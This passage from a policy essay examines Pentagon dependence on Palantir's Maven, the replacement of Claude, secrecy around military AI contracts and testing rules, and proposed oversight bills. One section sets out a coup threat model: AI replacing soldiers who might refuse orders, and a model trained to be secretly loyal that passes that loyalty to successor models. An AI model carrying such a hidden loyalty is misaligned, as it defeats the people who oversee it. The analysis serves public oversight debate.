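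Maven is so useful that it is hard to give up, and the Pentagon's commitment to it has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, then raised the ceiling a year later to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). For 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. That is nearly three times the combined ceilings of the July 2025 awards to four AI developers, though Palantir would not receive all of it.

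Palantir owns the platform, as Toh and Mullins note, so the military would have to replace the whole system to leave the company. A replacement would have to connect to the same data sources, and the American command for the Middle East alone had 179 of them in 2024. If each connection took one team two weeks, ten teams would need about eight months, not counting the time to retrain users and move their saved work. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the military's main command platform, it "would lock them in for a decade".

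### Seven months to remove Claude

Palantir's platform uses language models from other companies, and until 2026 Claude was the one inside Maven. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it had to replace Claude during a war:

- On 27 February Hegseth set a six-month period for Anthropic to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).
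- In March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that it would take more than a month even to start the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported these comments.
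- On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). It had planned to finish by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

Michael blamed the delay on earlier dependence on one supplier. He said classified networks are heavily protected, so connecting each new model takes engineers a lot of work.

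Switching suppliers in seven months is quick for military equipment, where replacing an aircraft takes decades, but slow for AI. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so if the Pentagon's only supplier had stopped improving, the military could have been as far behind the frontier as Chinese developers by the time it finished switching.

The effect of the change on performance is harder to judge. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had led the break with Anthropic and had an interest in defending the change.

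The Pentagon removed the model but kept Palantir's platform, which connects the data, the users and the weapons. Lock-in is therefore a greater danger with Palantir than with the developer of any one model.

### Signs of open competition

The market for AI models is more open than the market for missiles. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with four model developers for such networks. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

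New companies are also entering the market, including the start-up Reflection, one of the four developers. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that by April smaller defence AI companies were getting calls from generals and wealthy investors. These calls may not lead to contracts, and a company that fine-tunes models for the army does not compete with one that trains them from scratch. But the calls show that the loss of a large supplier can create openings for others.

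SpaceX is the most encouraging precedent. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in 2006 and then launched almost all of the Pentagon's most important satellites. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the chance to compete, won approval for these launches the next year and has since become a main supplier. But it had a rich founder, commercial customers and large NASA contracts, which most start-ups lack.

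Commercial sales are the main reason to expect AI to stay more competitive than weapons. A developer that loses a Pentagon contract can survive on its other customers and bid again later. Dubach predicts that AI companies will come to depend on defence money faster than Lockheed did. So far, though, Anthropic's commercial revenue has grown much faster than its Pentagon work. Even at Palantir, the government's share of revenue fell from 58.2% in 2021 to 53.7% in 2025.

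Fear of punishment could still reduce the number of suppliers. Seventeen former officials urged the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision to uphold Anthropic's exclusion, warning that it would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). A developer with a large commercial business might decide that a small contract is not worth the risk of a public blacklisting. There is little sign of this yet, since eight companies reached agreements with the Pentagon two months after Anthropic's exclusion.

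The other is control of something that rivals need. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide most of the cloud services the Pentagon runs its software on, and some of them also develop models. A start-up may therefore have to rent classified servers from a competitor. The Pentagon warned in its 2022 report that a company that supplies its rivals can refuse to serve them, raise their costs or learn their secrets. There is no public evidence that a cloud company has done any of this to an AI developer in military work.

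### Remedies and their costs

Each way in which government work narrows a market needs a different remedy.

| Problem | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies cannot afford clearances and compliance | Early sponsorship and shared classified servers | Vetting of companies that may never win a contract |
| Existing suppliers win the large awards | Several suppliers that compete for each order | Repeated security checks and smaller discounts |
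| Changing models takes too long | Interchangeable interfaces | Extra engineering, and less use of features that only one model has |
| A platform's owner controls access to information | Government-owned data in open formats | Storage, engineers and probably a higher price |
| Officials depend on suppliers to judge and run the technology | In-house expertise | High salaries and years of training |
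| Officials protect a supplier they cannot replace | A working alternative and independent review of mergers | Payment for spare capacity |

The Pentagon already uses flexible contracts to attract new suppliers. According to the Department of Defense, the number of companies selling it research and development rose by about 9% over ten years, while most other parts of the defence industry lost suppliers. But research may attract newcomers for other reasons, such as the lower cost of a laboratory compared with a shipyard.

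With an interchangeable interface, engineers publish what a privately owned component takes in and what it returns, so another company can build a replacement without seeing how the original works inside. Language models suit this approach well, since most of them take in text and return text. Palantir says its software works with many models. But two models can answer the same request differently, so the military must test each replacement and often rewrite the instructions it wrote for the old model.

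Interfaces that make an AI system more useful also make it harder to replace. An official complained to DefenseScoop in September that GenAI.mil could not run custom agents or connect to an email inbox, and that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. A chatbot with so few connections is easy to replace. Once agents can read a command's email and update its plans, they will save more time but be harder to remove.

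Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one fails, raises its prices or withdraws. It helps much less if every model reaches the user through the same platform. The owner of that platform could favour one developer or charge the others more for access, so the Pentagon still needs to control the data and the interfaces even when models compete.

The best time to secure these rights is while companies are still competing for the contract. The law generally forbids officials to require more than the standard rights as a condition of a contract, but they can give a bidder a better score for offering more. For Maven, the next obvious chance comes when Palantir's contract ends in 2029. To use it, the Pentagon would need to keep its own copy of the data, including the corrections users make when the system mislabels an object, in a form that other software can read.

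Officials also need enough technical knowledge to write such terms and to tell whether a supplier has met them. To hire people with that knowledge, the government would have to compete with companies that can pay several times a civil servant's salary. A team that can test models, maintain data systems and manage a change of supplier would meet most of the need, and it would cost much less than a public laboratory that trains frontier models.

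## What closer ties do to public oversight

Officials who work closely with AI companies learn things that outsiders cannot. The public benefits only if those officials share what they learn and are willing to act against the companies when necessary. In 2026 the Trump administration withheld most details of its military AI contracts and its rules for testing new models. It is less clear whether officials have been lenient with the companies, since they treated Anthropic very harshly.

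### Contracts that came out in court

The Pentagon announced the July 2025 awards with almost no detail. The public learned many of the terms nearly 14 months later, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Officials still blacked out descriptions of work later added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Of the agreements for classified networks, they had released only OpenAI's.

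One of the OpenAI papers, a contract version numbered P00003, is still in dispute. It lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must deliver and defines them as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document in which the company agreed to an expanded P00003. If that is the version The Intercept received, OpenAI promised the military a model that rarely refuses requests.

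OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract left it out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives some reasons to doubt this account. The reporters had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents they received was labelled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that they had the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said the document was not final and the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

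The denials could still be true. A draft can have the same number as the final version, and a lawyer who relies on an agency's files will repeat any mistakes in them. But the Pentagon's denial covers only "active" contracts, so it does not rule out an earlier one. The contract OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading. Officials blacked out all of its text, though they could settle the matter by releasing a few lines.

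AI companies cannot tell the public much about how the military uses their models, because they often don't know. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. The Miami Herald reported that in spring 2026 hundreds of Google employees urged their company to refuse classified work, partly because they would not find out about harmful uses.

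Congress has had little more success in getting information. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 6 July that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the May agreements allowed all "lawful operational use". As evidence of success, the Pentagon had publicly cited the 1.3 million employees who had used its AI tools, which shows that the tools are popular but not that they are accurate. Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether other companies had received terms that the Pentagon refused Anthropic, and how officials check targets that AI suggests. She gave Hegseth two weeks to reply.

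A single senator cannot force an answer, and a committee can normally issue a subpoena only if the majority party agrees. The armed services committees review classified programmes every year, so secrecy alone does not explain this gap in oversight.

### Rules that only the companies have read

On 1 August 2026, officials finished the detailed rules for the voluntary 30-day pre-release review scheme. Three days later, they discussed the rules at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration does not plan to publish the rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

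Leaks have revealed some of the scheme's contents. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. The scheme leaves out open-weight models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that it therefore misses the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

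Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and detailed results could help attackers. The rules could be public while the tests stay secret, but the administration has not published even the definitions or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

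Outsiders have tried several ways to get the rules:

- The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).
- A week later more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish them, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.
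- By mid-September the government had given Protect Democracy 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the disclosure as "very" partial.
- In November a White House office refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

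The government has also stopped publishing its test results. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent leader, and the administration recently asked its officials to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

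In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models were shared with partners. That may be a good reason for a short delay. But if American testers don't publish their findings and British testers have to wait, the public has no government assessment of a model when the model is released.

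### Reasons to go easy on a company

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when regulation makes the company less valuable. OpenAI's executives suggested that the US government hold 5% of the company. With that stake, the government would lose $852 million on paper, about 85 times CAISI's annual budget, if a safety rule cut OpenAI's March valuation by 2%. The official who wrote the rule would lose nothing, but politicians who had promised voters a dividend from the shares might have to explain why it had shrunk.

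The government already has a financial interest in the success of OpenAI and its competitors, because it taxes their profits. A stake in only one company gives the government a reason to favour that company over the others.

Military dependence may create a stronger interest in leaving a model untested, because commanders cannot pause a war for a long investigation. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth's ban. If testers found during a bombing campaign that a model often mistook schools for barracks, commanders would have to stop using it or defend it, so they would have good reason to hope that nobody ran the test.

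The Pentagon has sharply reduced its testing of major weapons and its assessment of risks to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The cuts make it less likely that anyone in the Pentagon will find a serious fault, but they apply to weapons in general, so they do not prove that officials are protecting AI companies. The Brennan Center also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from suppliers to monitor AI systems that the suppliers own.

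Officials blacklisted Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, not for selling an unsafe product. The case therefore may not ease this worry, even though they punished a supplier they still needed. Close ties could make officials more willing to overlook a model's faults while also making them insist that its maker do what they want.

Regulatory capture, a public body's drift towards serving the industry it should supervise, can also produce rules that are too strict. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes a press report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt restrictions that kept competitors behind. The framework left open-weight models alone, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have wanted. Huang had met Trump the week before officials presented it, but the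 meeting may have changed nothing, since there are other reasons not to restrict models that anyone can copy. Because the rules and discussions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whose arguments prevailed.

Family connections raise similar questions. Warren asked why the Pentagon chose Reflection, which had not yet released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, an investment firm that has backed Reflection. Warren gave no evidence of improper contact, and the Pentagon may simply have wanted an American supplier of open-weight models. Publishing the selection criteria would help explain why it chose Reflection.

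### Officials and executives who change places

In 2019, 14 of the largest defence contractors employed about 1,700 people who had recently held senior or procurement posts at the Pentagon, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. An earlier GAO study found 2,435 such people at 52 contractors in 2006. GAO estimated that at least 422 of them could have been working on contracts connected with their former agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen.

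Nine is less than 0.4% of 2,435, so the most obvious conflict of interest seems to have been rare. A more common problem may be that officials still in government avoid offending a company that might hire them, which would not show up in a count of former officials. The law restricts how former officials may lobby their old colleagues, but usually lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes.

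No comparable count exists for AI companies, but there are several well-known cases:

- Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board four months later.
- Trump chose Elon Musk in late 2024 to help lead a government cost-cutting office, as Fortune (2024) reported. Musk left in May 2025, and his company xAI won its Pentagon award in July.
- In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief.
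- Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, became an outside adviser to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware.

None of these cases proves that a company got special treatment. Buchanan has publicly called for compulsory audits of AI developers, including Anthropic. Nakasone knows how foreign spies work, which is useful to a company that needs to protect its models from theft. Musk's case raises more concern, because he held power over federal spending while he owned xAI, which was about to win a federal award. But the Pentagon gave three of xAI's competitors awards with the same maximum value.

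A long ban on moving between government and industry would make it hard for government to hire people who can test frontier AI models, since many of them work for the companies that make the models. A narrower rule could stop officials from making decisions about a recent or likely future employer and require them to disclose job negotiations. It would still let a testing centre hire from industry.

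### Power in a few hands

The most serious argument about oversight is that advanced AI could help a small group seize a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that a leader who wants to take power illegally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI could do most of the work of soldiers and officials, the plotters would need far fewer people.

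A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose a plot fails if any essential participant refuses, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. With 20 participants, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%. With three, it is 73%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a plot to seize power easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys only the leader. Someone inside a company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that model could pass the loyalty on to models it helps build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to a model that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The plotters could be company executives, military officers or a head of state.

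State involvement should make it harder for a company's chief executive to seize power. Government testers might notice a hidden loyalty in a model, although tests only sample its behaviour. Officials with early access also learn about powerful new models that developers might otherwise use in secret. The Pentagon's use of several suppliers helps too, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model would probably not appear in all the others.

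The same involvement can make it easier for a president to seize power. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was deciding in July 2026 which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The voluntary scheme also limits the access of a company's own employees during the review, so for up to 30 days officials could have better access to the strongest model than most of the people who built it. A model with "minimal refusal rates", if the Pentagon ever gets one, would also be less likely to refuse orders the way the Soviet unit did.

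State involvement makes a takeover less likely only if it adds people who can find out about a plot and stop it. Testing by a civilian agency that reports to Congress would do that, whereas secret testing by a few officials who answer to the president mostly moves power from one small group to another. The American system is now closer to the second arrangement, though competing developers and independent courts still limit the president.

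No direct evidence supports the argument, because nobody has carried out such a coup. It also assumes that AI will be able to replace most of an army or a civil service, which current models cannot do, and will have robots or weapons to control. But a government that waited until such systems existed would find it harder to spread control of them.

### Checks that come with a contract

Defenders of closer ties can answer that defence contractors face more scrutiny than ordinary software companies. The Intercept could sue for the Pentagon contracts because they were government records, whereas a private agreement between Anthropic and a bank is not open to records requests. The lawsuit over Anthropic's blacklisting also made internal Pentagon memos public. Congress can ask the GAO to examine a military programme. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence,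 published a review of how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven.

Employees also have a financial reason to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a contractor's fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. If an AI company knowingly gave the Pentagon false test results and had to repay $10 million, the employee who sued could get $1.5 million to $3 million. The law does not apply if the company deceives only the public.

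These checks are weaker for AI than for a traditional weapons programme. Pentagon auditors mainly examine costs, and they usually don't examine even those for commercial AI products. Inspectors general also depend on the president not dismissing them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

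The other main defence of closer ties is that officials with access understand the risks better. Some evidence supports this. In May 2026 CAISI agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured fast innovation without guardrails. Officials' greater knowledge may have contributed to the change, but so may public alarm about AI-assisted hacking.

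Moving the testers closer to the president could also bring them more money and influence, as some people told the Associated Press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The officials might persuade the president to act sooner on a dangerous model. But without published results, Congress could not tell whether he had ignored their advice.

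### What the bills and the new evaluators would correct

Three proposals in Congress would give AI oversight a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had passed by early December.

Meanwhile, AI companies have given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to its employees'. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), announcing embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

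| Proposal | Main check | What it would correct best | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, independent evaluation and incident reports | Secrecy about the safety of new models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Developers' power to release a dangerous model | More power for officials, who could favour some companies |
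| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties | Companies' power to judge their own models, and regulators' leniency | A long wait, since most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Outside evaluators | Direct access and published findings | Companies' power to judge their own models | Limits on scope and publication that companies help to set |

The FRONTIER Act addresses secrecy most directly. It grew out of a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and overridden some state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, so that people can question its decisions. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press releases, still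 wanted the July version to have clearer auditing rules and to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the regulator more power, and that could make favouritism worse. An official who can delay any release can help one developer by delaying another's. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk.

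The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act deals with captured regulators differently. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue even if federal officials preferred to protect the company. The hospital would still have to show which model caused the damage, which may be hard if the court cannot see the company's records.

All three bills would put the regulator in the department that holds the government's Intel shares and runs export controls. If that department later held shares in OpenAI, its officials would be regulating a company whose value they had a reason to protect. Congress could avoid this by giving the shares to a separate fund or by creating an independent commission to regulate instead.

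The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can start sooner than any regulator. They also reduce the conflict of interest that arises when companies forecast their own models' risks for the Pentagon. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements are voluntary, and evaluators may hesitate to embarrass a company if they want to keep their access.

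A wider voluntary agreement provides weaker oversight. On 29 September, six companies signed a commitment at the White House that includes independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the agreement as self-regulation. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

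These measures focus on how companies build and release models, so they would reveal little about what the military does with its own copies. Neither Anthropic nor METR's staff at Anthropic can see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Congress could use the annual defence bill to require the Pentagon to publish the usage limits in every AI contract, and to give the armed services committees the full contracts, the Pentagon's test results and its reports of serious errors.
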